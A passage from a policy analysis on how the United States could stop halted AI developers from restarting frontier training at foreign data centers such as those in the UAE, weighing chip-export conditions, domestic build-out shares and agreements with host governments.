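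Conditions are easy to write but slow down ordinary business. If they delayed each 100 MW data center by six months, the loss would be about $350 million per site at American values. They also reduce goodwill. Emirati leaders grew frustrated with the slow approvals of 2025, and the administration dropped the conditions partly to get Emirati investments moving again. Just Security also suggests releasing chips to the Gulf in stages, each dependent on equal progress in building at home. This would combine a condition with a home share and let Washington stop deliveries before a foreign site reached frontier scale.

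**Agreements with host governments** can lead those governments to refuse permission, which a developer can't overcome with more money or speed. They also work against developers from any country and at sites that are already running. In the UAE, the United States could build on the US-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership, the government-to-government framework under which the U.S. Department of Commerce announced the campus. Just Security describes a proposal for a "data embassy," which would go further than a promise not to host by putting data in a foreign data center under US jurisdiction. An American order might then apply directly to a training run in Abu Dhabi. It isn't known whether US officials have adopted the idea.

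The United States would have to give hosts whatever they ask for in return for turning away halted developers. It has already given the UAE its best offer, near-free access to chips, and according to Just Security it got no new security commitments in return. It could still offer to extend G42's exemption. It could offer democracies something like the plan that Phillips-Robins and colleagues propose, in which coalition members get preferential access to chips and keep to shared standards. Those standards could include a ban on hosting halted developers, but the UAE, the host that matters most in 2028, wouldn't qualify for a coalition of democracies.

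A home share or a condition on use would do the most against a company like OpenAI that is already a tenant abroad, because the company could otherwise restart training there before diplomats had made much progress with the host government. Host agreements would do more against a developer that still had to find a site.
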